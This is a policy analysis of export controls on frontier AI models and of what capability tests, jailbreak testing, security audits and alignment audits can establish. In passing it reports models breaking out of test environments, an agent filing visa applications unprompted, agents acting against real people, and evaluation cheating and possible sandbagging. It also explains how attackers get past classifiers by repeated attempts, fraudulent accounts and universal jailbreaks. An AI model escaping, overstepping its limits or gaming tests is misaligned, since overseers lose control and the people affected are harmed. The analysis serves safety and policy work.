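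Weights could still fall under the regulation's catch-all clauses, which cover unlisted items. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs permission because an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. This works much like an is-informed letter. However, the regulation defines military end use mainly as making or maintaining military equipment, so a foreign intelligence service's use of a model to break into networks doesn't obviously qualify. Another clause concerns surveillance technology that a government might use for repression, and a member state can also control unlisted items for public security reasons.

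The regulation defines exports to include sending software or technology electronically to a place outside the EU, or making it available electronically to people there. This seems to cover a French developer letting a customer in Brazil download its model weights. It is much less clear that letting the customer query the model remotely counts, because the customer never receives the software. The regulation also has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so letting a Canadian engineer open the weights file in Paris would not normally count as an export.

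Britain kept the older EU rules when it left the EU and now maintains its own lists. In 2024 it added entries for semiconductor and quantum technology, but none for model weights. Its military end-use clause is broader than the EU's. Since 2022, the government has been able to require a licence for unlisted items going to the armed forces of an embargoed country, including China, even if the items will not go into military equipment. This is the nearest British counterpart to the provision on military intelligence that Lutnick cited. It covers only certain users in certain countries, so a British minister would struggle to use it to cut off all users abroad.

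### Permission to enter a market

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can evaluate such a model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through an API or other technical means. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to apply from August 2026.

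If the Commission had used its powers under the AI Act against Fable, customers in the EU would have lost access to the model whatever their nationality, and Americans in the United States would have kept it. On paper, Lutnick's order did the opposite. The AI Act would not stop a European developer from sending a dangerous model to Brazil if the developer never offered it in the EU.

Safety evidence is better suited to market-entry law than to export controls. Regulators deciding whether to allow a product onto a market mainly need to know whether it is safe enough for the people it will affect, and testing the product can provide much of the answer. An export licence depends much more on who the buyer is and what the buyer intends, which no test of the model can establish.

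The United States could also adopt a market-entry rule. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring models to pass tests for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control before they enter the American market. The requirement could apply to both Chinese and American models. The article appeared after the release of Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Such a rule is difficult to apply to downloadable models because a regulator can stop companies from selling them but can hardly withdraw them.

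### Customers after the June shutdown

During the 18 days without Fable, foreign companies learned that an American supplier could suddenly lose the right to serve them. Allied politicians complained, and Legion sued. Reports soon followed that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. HSF Kramer (2026) concluded that businesses outside the United States had to ask whether they should rely on American AI at all. The firm advised clients to review supplier contracts and make contingency plans.

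A hospital in Copenhagen could ask for a contract with advance notice, a refund, or a guaranteed switch to an older model, but no contract can make Anthropic break American law. The June order did not cover the company's other models, so switching to one of them would have worked then. A broader order would prevent that.

HSF Kramer also notes that Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive. This could make a second order worse for foreigners. In June, Americans lost access too, and American companies had reason to press for its return. If Anthropic can check nationality next time, it may be able to keep serving Americans, and the government would face less pressure at home to back down.

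A model that runs on the customer's own computers offers the surest protection, because the US government cannot switch it off. Many of the strongest such models are Chinese, however, and China's draft export controls create some uncertainty about them too. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns Indian businesses that future releases and commercial terms could change. Copies they have already downloaded would keep working. A government could instead fund a domestic model, which would protect its hospitals from both US and Chinese restrictions, but only if it were good enough that they wanted to use it.

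### UK AISI as a foreign tester

UK AISI tests American models, including Fable and GPT-6 Astra, because their developers give it access. It has no legal power to require a company in California to provide a model.

American export law treats a foreign government agency as a foreign person. Lutnick's letter made no reported exception for safety testing, so UK AISI would have needed a licence to keep using Fable or Mythos 5, even if its testers were American. The partial reopening on June 26 would not have helped, because the annex reportedly listed only American organisations. The institute would therefore also have needed American permission to check the repaired version.

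A lasting rule of this kind would prevent Britain from examining American models before the British public uses them. Britain would lose access to versions without classifiers, such as the version of Astra it tested, from which testers can learn far more about what a model can do. British ministers would then depend on American officials or the developer to describe the danger. The United States would also lose a tester outside the department that issues the licences.

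The institute could still study any model whose weights are public. It has already tested Kimi K3, which broke out of its testing environment, according to Ding and Anderson. Britain might therefore end up knowing more about the best Chinese models than about the best American ones.

A reasonable argument against exempting foreign testers is that adversaries would like to steal or borrow a model without its classifiers, and every additional organisation with access gives them another way to reach it. But UK AISI is a single, known agency of a close ally, and it can test a model remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

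An ordinary licence would be a clumsy solution because BIS takes about two months on average to process an application, roughly twice as long as the American government's own review period for a new model. A standing exemption for named testing bodies would be quicker. It would also have a precedent, since American export law already has a licence exception for some exports to cooperating governments.

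## Which reasons for restricting access safety evidence can answer

Accounts of the June order describe several concerns. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, other officials talked about a jailbreak, and Semafor's source said a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic's new classifier addressed only the jailbreak.

A state may want to keep a model from foreigners because someone could use it to do harm, a rival could copy it, a rival state could grow stronger through ordinary use, or the model might act beyond its instructions. Officials often cite several of these reasons together, but each calls for different evidence before access becomes acceptable.

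### Harm by a user

When BIS introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited an American intelligence assessment that AI models could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and support powerful cyberattacks. BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could give a layperson protocols for making a weapon and help when a step went wrong.

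A developer can answer this worry by showing that its model cannot give serious help with such work, which requires a capability evaluation. If the model can give such help, the developer has to show that its safeguards block it. An official might also accept weaker safeguards if only known people with good reasons can use the model.

Misuse is a weak reason for treating foreign users differently from domestic ones. An American chemist and a Norwegian chemist could misuse the same answer, and a classifier that stops one should stop the other. Foreign users are harder to investigate and prosecute, which justifies some extra caution. But if the safeguards are good enough for domestic users, the case for denying access to foreign users has to rest mostly on reasons other than misuse.

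### Copying by distillation

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, officially stated this worry in a memorandum of April 23, 2026. He accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

A rival distils a model by sending it a large set of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. It can repeat the process wherever its model is still weak. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns that query a model millions of times. Defense One (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

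That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that seem to come from one list. Safeguard tests are of little help here because the individual questions can be harmless. They are still somewhat relevant, because Kratsios wrote that the campaigns also used "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*).

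A rival's distilled copy of a model does not include the original's classifiers, and it learns to refuse only if the rival leaves refusals in the training data or adds its own. Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. He also said the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American models.

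The public evidence on the scale of distillation comes largely from the companies that complain of it. Just Security favours sanctions against the Chinese developers but concedes that the public record does not show how much any of them depends on distillation. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would require the government to identify the attackers and their methods within 180 days. American developers could also pool what they know about suspicious accounts, but they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

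To reassure an export official, a developer would have to show that it catches such a campaign before its operators collect many answers. An examiner could test this by running a mock campaign through fake accounts and counting the exchanges completed before the developer noticed.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the original model and doesn't need to train an imitation. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in a 2024 report that this would give an attacker "direct access to the crown jewels of an AI developer's work". The developer might not notice, because a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the file, as SecurityWeek pointed out.

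RAND's report defines five security levels for model weights. The Substack post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, explains that the lowest level, SL1, means resisting attackers with little skill or money, and the highest, SL5, means resisting expert nation states. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The summary counts 38 distinct ways to attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals who want money to highly resourced state operations.

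A data centre that keeps out a ransomware gang may still be open to an intelligence service, so an official who reads a security audit has to ask which attackers the auditor considered. According to multipliercg, the SL5 Task Force has been working to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt. Auditors may therefore lack a settled standard for the attackers that export officials fear most.

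The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required security evidence. It would have let companies based in the United States or one of the 18 favoured places store controlled weights in most other countries without a licence, provided the data centre met certain conditions. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the centre's security every year, and the weights had to sit on devices that no other organisation used. The operator also had to vet staff and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

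The operator would also have had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API secured against extraction. For example, a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. An interface that lets out about 127 kilobytes a second could release that much in six months.

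A speed limit of this kind is less effective against distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged produced six kilobytes of text, or about a thousand words, the total would be 96 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the weights file in the example.

BIS did not require any test of the model's refusals or aims as a condition of this arrangement. This makes sense if the main fear was theft, since a thief can remove refusals with further training.

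A rival can also copy the methods used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to these methods and reports that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired two years' worth of methods would need only an eighth as much computing. Methods can leak in a conversation or a conference talk, so a developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. The deemed-export rule fits this risk fairly well.

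### A rival's gain from ordinary use

BIS has stated this reason most clearly about chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". In BIS's January 2025 announcement of the Diffusion Rule, a senior BIS official applied similar reasoning to AI, speaking of countering its potential use in "weapons systems and other military activities".

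The economic version has a basis in statute. Under the Export Control Reform Act, which BIS quoted in the same rule, national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, has promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

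To make access acceptable here, someone has to show, with evidence about the customer, that the customer will not strengthen the rival enough to matter. In a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, BIS required customer screening against unauthorised remote users and kept its controls on military uses. It also capped total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

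Such checks are at least relevant to concerns about military strength. Concerns about economic strength are harder to address. A Chinese shoe manufacturer that uses a model only for the purposes it declared still makes China's economy slightly stronger, so an official who objects to any economic gain has no reason to be reassured by proof of the company's honesty.

BIS did not go that far in the Diffusion Rule, which let approved foreign data centres give customers access to models through an API but forbade them to support Chinese military and intelligence bodies. In the November rule on remote access to chips, BIS excluded some commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show people and do not generate content. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes the exclusion as narrow. The exclusion works because a recommender system has a limited purpose, whereas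 a general-purpose model can help with both shoe designs and missile software.

Better safety may even strengthen the case for restriction, because a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete the wrong files is more useful to armies as well as factories. Under China's draft catalogue, a high rank for "safety performance" could trigger a licence requirement, which is consistent with this reasoning.

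Some restrictions may have little to do with the model or its users. Jenner & Block suggested that new AI controls could give the United States leverage in trade negotiations. If a government withholds access for that reason, its decision to restore access will depend more on the other country's concessions than on any audit.

### The model's own conduct

American export officials have said little about models that act beyond their instructions. When BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, it listed weapons development, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, which are all things people do with a model. China's commerce ministry, however, included human control of AI among the aims of its October draft. The White House Accord also addresses the danger of models acting beyond their instructions, but not as a condition of foreign access.

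The extreme case, which multipliercg lists among the dangers of poor security, is a model that copies its own weights to outside computers and spreads beyond anyone's control. In a milder case, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department while the company was testing it.

To answer this concern, a developer would have to show that the model pursues only the aims its developer intended and stays within its limits even when nobody seems to be watching. Alignment audits and interpretability address this directly. Security measures might also contain a model that misbehaved, although RAND designed its security levels to protect against human attackers.

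As with misuse, a customer's nationality matters little. A model that exceeds its instructions for a foreign customer would probably do so for a domestic one. Location matters more once the weights are abroad, because the original developer may be unable to shut down the copy. This reason therefore supports limits on sending weights abroad better than it supports limits on foreigners who only query the model.

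### Matching the evidence to the reasons

| Reason for restricting access | What would make access acceptable | Safety evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A user may do harm | The model cannot give serious help, or its safeguards withhold that help | Capability evaluations and safeguard tests |
| A rival may copy the model | The weights are secure against that rival, and the developer catches bulk querying early | Security audits and usage monitoring |
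| The model may act beyond its instructions | It has no unintended aims and keeps to its limits | Alignment audits and interpretability |
| A rival state may gain strength from ordinary use | The customer adds little to the rival's strength | None of these; officials need evidence about the customer |

A test can be relevant to a reason for restricting access but too weak to show whether that reason holds. The table is also a simplification. Usage monitoring might expose a military user who hid carelessly, and a capability evaluation might show that a model is not capable enough to help an army much. But that evaluation result would not show that the model is safe, and it would hardly apply to a frontier model.

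### A perfectly obedient model in a hostile army

Suppose auditors have proved that a model does exactly what its operator asks and has no hidden aims. A hostile army uses the model to schedule fuel deliveries, translate intercepted radio traffic and repair drone software. The audit is correct, and it makes the model more valuable to the army, which now knows that the model will do what it asks.

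Safeguards would help only a little against military use. A classifier might block a request to plan an attack, but a fuel schedule for tanks looks much like one for supermarket lorries. To tell the two apart, the exporting state would have to know who the customer was.

Even if an aligned model would refuse to help an aggressor, an army could get its help by lying about who it was. A state that exports such models might not want them to judge wars either. The United States has limited vendors' power to withhold AI from its own forces. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, a June 2026 memorandum from Trump requires commercial vendors to get government approval before disabling or changing AI that American forces depend on.

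A hostile army would want the same guarantee but could not get it from an American developer, which could close the army's account. The army would therefore have a strong motive to steal the weights.

### A model that refuses everything, until someone steals it

In another case, a model refuses every harmful request in testing, but a foreign intelligence service breaks into the developer's servers, copies the weights and retrains the model until it complies. The test results still apply to the developer's own service but not to the stolen copy. An alignment audit has the same limitation, because the auditors examined the model before the thief changed it.

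The value of evidence about safeguards depends on evidence about security. If only safeguards hold back a model's dangerous abilities, an official should find out who could steal the model before giving much weight to its refusals.

An export control might not have helped in this case. A licence requirement can keep weights out of a poorly guarded data centre abroad, but neither it nor a ban on remote use by foreigners would stop a thief from breaking into servers in California. The ban could hinder distillation, though a rival that already uses false accounts would presumably try to pass as American.

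### Weak safeguards and screened hospitals

Suppose a model fails most safeguard tests. It answers questions about lethal doses and dangerous pathogens, which doctors sometimes need to ask. Its developer offers it only to 40 foreign hospitals, each of which it has checked. The developer gives accounts to named staff and logs their questions.

The model would be a poor choice for the public, but the risk of misuse at the hospitals may be low. BIS accepted the general point when it wrote that AI could bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". Commerce followed similar reasoning when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 before letting the public use Fable. Regulators should not restrict access solely because a model fails a safeguard test when screening users prevents much of the misuse that the safeguards are meant to stop.

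Some risk would remain, because a criminal might steal a doctor's password or an employee might misuse an account. The developer would need to show that it checks identities, reviews the logs and closes suspicious accounts quickly. If the hospitals held the weights, officials would also need a security audit of each site, and one hospital with weak security could expose the model to theft.

Screening the staff also does nothing about the model's own behavior. The model could alter patient records without permission even if every doctor were honest, so the hospitals would still have good reason to ask for an alignment audit.

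### "Safe", "aligned" and "safe to export"

A claim that a model is safe is usually about what the model and its safeguards will do in a particular setting, while a claim that it is aligned means that it pursues the aims its developer intended. Whether the model is safe to export also depends on who receives it, in what form and for what use, and on which state is judging.

The army's model is aligned but not safe to export to that army. The model for hospitals could be safe to export to the hospitals even though it would be unsafe for the public. Officials in Washington and Paris could agree with everything in the same test report and still reasonably reach different decisions about a customer in Shanghai, because their countries have different rivals.

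The decision to allow access can change without any change to the model. If a Chinese state-owned company bought the hospital group, every test of the model would still be valid, but an American official might want to end the group's access, and the developer could not restore it by improving a classifier.

A government that calls a model "unsafe" without saying which danger it means leaves the developer to guess what evidence to bring.

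## What tests of capabilities and safeguards can establish

Capability evaluations measure how much a model could help with something harmful, and attempts to bypass its safeguards show how much of that help a user can get. The numbers from both are easy to misread.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI tests hacking ability partly with short puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Each puzzle tests a particular skill. A real attack takes dozens of actions in sequence across many machines, so the institute also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses.

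One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine, and work out how some of the software operates. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. Counting steps lets testers distinguish a model that almost reached the database from one that made little or no progress. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

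The testers connect the model to a program that lets it run commands on a computer equipped with standard hacking tools. The model reads the result of each command and chooses what to do next. It continues until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 at advertised prices.

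As a trusted partner, UK AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers when it tests a model. The tests then show what the underlying model can do, which is closer to what someone who stole the weights would have than to what a paying customer gets. Testing this way also has risks. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's evaluations, which had internet access and ran without the classifiers, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

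Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps on The Last Ones and never finished in ten runs, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten runs. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

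With only ten runs, a model that finishes three times could have a true completion rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. The scores therefore don't show that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good as the older one, or that GPT-5.5 matched the older one. Better evidence that Mythos Preview improved is that the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before.

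### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model that finishes the range once without cheating is able to finish it. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers stopped it too early or gave it poor tools.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens the test allows. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that Mythos Preview could not finish it. The institute also found that models solved about 8% of its shorter tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a lower bound on what the model can do, and Mythos Preview's was still rising at 100 million tokens.

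Tests with a fixed token budget also miss the most worrying abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. On the institute's shorter tasks, one recent model could reliably do about 40 minutes' worth of expert work with 2.5 million tokens, and about four hours' worth with 50 million, which a hostile state could afford.

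A model can also get stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the older Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before that equipment. UK AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A human attacker could have got it past the obstacle. Another model might also continue from where it stopped. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a case in which one model built on another's progress.

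A success also needs checking, because models sometimes cheat. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model analysed sometimes attempted a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for leaked answers. A model that succeeds this way looks better at the intended task than it is. The institute's staff read the records of runs by hand before publishing results, and say that to the best of their knowledge undetected cheating has not inflated the published results. A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, which would make a failure even harder to interpret.

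Even a genuine success applies only to the conditions of the test. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but UK AISI can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. Both UK AISI and RAND want future tests to include active defenders.

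Tests can also become too easy to be useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but models with similar scores on an easy test may still differ a great deal. On UK AISI's six longest puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded every time and GPT-5.5 nearly every time, so those puzzles could hardly rank the two models. If a government set a licensing threshold on such a test, every frontier model would soon exceed it.

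### Trying to break the safeguards

To test safeguards, skilled testers leave the classifiers on and try to get help that the product should withhold. They need to know in advance what counts as a success. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- "Prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- "High-risk dual use", such as developing exploits. Security professionals do this legitimately, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
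- "Low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers let many of these requests through but block a large share as a precaution.
- Benign use, such as debugging or asking about historical flaws, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

Getting Fable to produce a new, working exploit counts as a bypass, but getting it to explain a famous old vulnerability does not. Answers in the low-risk category are harder to classify, and a developer and an official could disagree about them in good faith, as they did in June.

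Testers can report the share of attempts that the safeguards block, or whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. A classifier might block 99.9% of a large set of known attacks and still miss a new jailbreak that works on every request.

Anthropic said in June that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, and on June 30 that none was yet known. This is evidence in Fable's favour, because testers have found universal jailbreaks in other leading models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that one got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers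 before release, so he knows the field well but also has an interest in more outside testing.

The result suggests that people with the testers' skills, tools and time probably couldn't easily find a universal jailbreak. It doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists. It is also weak evidence about narrow jailbreaks, since Amazon's researchers found one within two days of the release.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

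A classifier that blocks 99% of harmful requests can still fail against an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99^*n*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the classifier blocks 99% | Chance if it blocks 99.9% |
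|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 7% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 693 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A patient person could make 69 attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make 693 much faster. Letting through a tenth as many requests forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts. That is useful, but it does not stop an attacker if attempts cost nothing.

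Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for its new classifier is not directly comparable with the figures in this table, because it covers only one known technique. A "success" in the table means that a request got past the classifier, whether or not the answer was useful.

Real attempts aren't independent either. If a classifier blocks a request, it will probably block a slightly reworded version too, so an unimaginative attacker could fail far more than 69 times. A clever attacker learns from each failure and can reuse whatever works. Suppose 100 attackers each make the same number of attempts, and one has a method that always works while the other 99 have methods that never work. The classifier blocks 99% of the attempts, but the one attacker can still get as much help as they want. If that attacker publishes the method, the others can use it too, and the block rate falls sharply.

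An average block rate doesn't show officials whether failures are scattered across many attackers or concentrated in one reliable method, known as a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is more useful for a harmful project that takes several steps. Someone who needs ten separate answers, and whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of getting through, would need about 1,000 attempts on average, while someone with a reliable universal jailbreak might need ten.

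### What monitoring and bans change

Those 1,000 attempts would include about 990 blocked requests, which should attract attention. If the developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has only about a 5% chance of getting anything through before losing the account. The attacker would need 14 accounts to reach an even chance.

That is a serious obstacle only if it is hard to open 14 accounts. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's complaint about distillation would allow about 120,000 attempts at five per account. Checking customers' identities and linking related accounts can therefore matter as much as improving the classifier. A rule that is too strict would shut out honest users. For example, a hospital's security team might trigger five blocks in a morning while repairing its own systems.

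Monitoring is less useful against someone who already has a reliable jailbreak, because the developer may not see a series of blocked requests. The developer then has to detect the misuse from the model's answers or the pattern of use, and may do so after the attacker has received some help but before they finish a long project.

None of these safeguards work once users have the weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts. The developer could not have stopped them by closing their account, because users can run an open-weight model without one.

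### When testers find nothing

If *n* independent trials all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. This follows from the formula used in the table. If the success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* trials fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If 1,000 trials all fail, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

The rule suits tests that evaluators can repeat under the same conditions. For example, Opus 4.6 failed to finish The Last Ones in any of ten runs. The rule's approximation gives an upper bound of 30% on its success rate, and the exact calculation gives 26%. A model that finishes one run in four could therefore plausibly fail ten times in a row, which is another reason not to read much into a failure.

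The same rule does not apply to thousands of hours of expert testing, because the hours are not independent trials of the same product. If testers spent 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, the rule cannot be used to conclude that people would find one at most about once in every 1,000 hours. An expert may spend a whole week on one idea, and ten experts who read the same papers may try the same ideas. The developer may also repair the safeguards during testing, so that the early hours were spent on a version that no longer exists.

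The people who attack a model after its release may be less skilled than those who tested it, but there are far more of them, and some may have methods that no tester thought of. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of manual searching before such a technique is invented provide little evidence of how a model would fare afterwards.

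Even if the rule did apply, the result might not be reassuring, because users worldwide can spend more hours attacking a product in a day than its testers did in months. At one discovery per 1,000 hours, the highest rate consistent with the tests, a thousand people working for eight hours would be expected to find eight universal jailbreaks, though the true rate could be zero.

Officials would learn more from safeguard tests if developers reported how many people looked for flaws, how skilled they were, what they knew about the safeguards, and how many different approaches they tried. An examiner could also measure how good the testers are by secretly adding a known flaw to a copy of the safeguards and seeing whether they find it. If they miss it, their failure to find other flaws is weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

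Silence from outside researchers is also weak evidence that safeguards work, because many of them can't speak freely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to disclose their findings. Most other developers do not accept jailbreaks in their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

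Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable is more open. Anyone can report one without signing such an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay for reports, so some skilled researchers may spend their time elsewhere.

### What a bypass adds

Even a confirmed bypass may make little difference if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The counterfactual gain is the difference between what an attacker can do with the bypass and without it. If a jailbroken model finds a flaw that any free scanning tool would also find, the gain is practically zero.

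Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate that the advantage an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do. Jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw at the time would have given an attacker an enormous advantage because no other tool could find it, but the same model behaviour gives no advantage today because every scanner detects the flaw.

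For hacking, the most important comparison is with the best open-weight models, since an attacker can use them without classifiers or monitoring. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. It did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on AISI's shorter tasks, and about as well as a closed model nearly seven months older on AISI's cyber ranges. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

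A way to bypass a closed model's safeguards may lose much of its value within a year, as open models catch up. But UK AISI warns that open models may not repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a later joint test with CAISI, it found that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. Officials therefore can't assume that a given ability will be freely available within a year.

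An attacker might also prefer a weaker model that is cheap and private to a stronger one whose developer might call the police. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, roughly half as much as with Opus 4.6.

An export official should compare what a foreign user could do by bypassing a model's safeguards with what that user could still do if the government refused access to the model. The comparison should include Chinese models that anyone can download, but it needn't include another American model that the government could also restrict. If the comparison included such models, two American developers with weak safeguards could each say, correctly, that bypassing its own safeguards adds nothing to what the other's model already allows, and neither would have a reason to fix them.

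### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic has published a draft of the scale for grading jailbreaks that it began developing with other companies in June. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
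- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a link with other known jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

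Suppose a researcher in Oslo finds a jailbreak that makes a model write attacks on one type of flaw in payroll software. The model takes an hour to write an attack that would take an experienced hacker a week, but only a third of its attacks work. The researcher needed two months and great skill at prompting to find the jailbreak, and she tells only the developer about it.

The capability gain is fairly high because the jailbreak speeds up experts, though it is somewhat lower if recognising the failed attacks takes expertise. Breadth is low because the technique works on only one type of flaw. Ease of weaponization depends on how hard the technique is to use once someone knows it, not on the two months it took to find. If every attack still needs many careful prompts, the score is low. Discoverability is zero while the researcher and the developer keep the technique secret.

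Suppose that someone else finds the technique and posts a program that runs it automatically. Ease and discoverability both rise sharply, and the level may rise too, even though the model hasn't changed. If a free open-weight model can write the same attacks six months later, the capability gain falls to zero and a new assessment would give CJS-0. But if one of the attacks had revealed a previously unknown, critical flaw in software that most hospitals use, the assessor could have raised the level at the start, even though the technique was narrow and secret.

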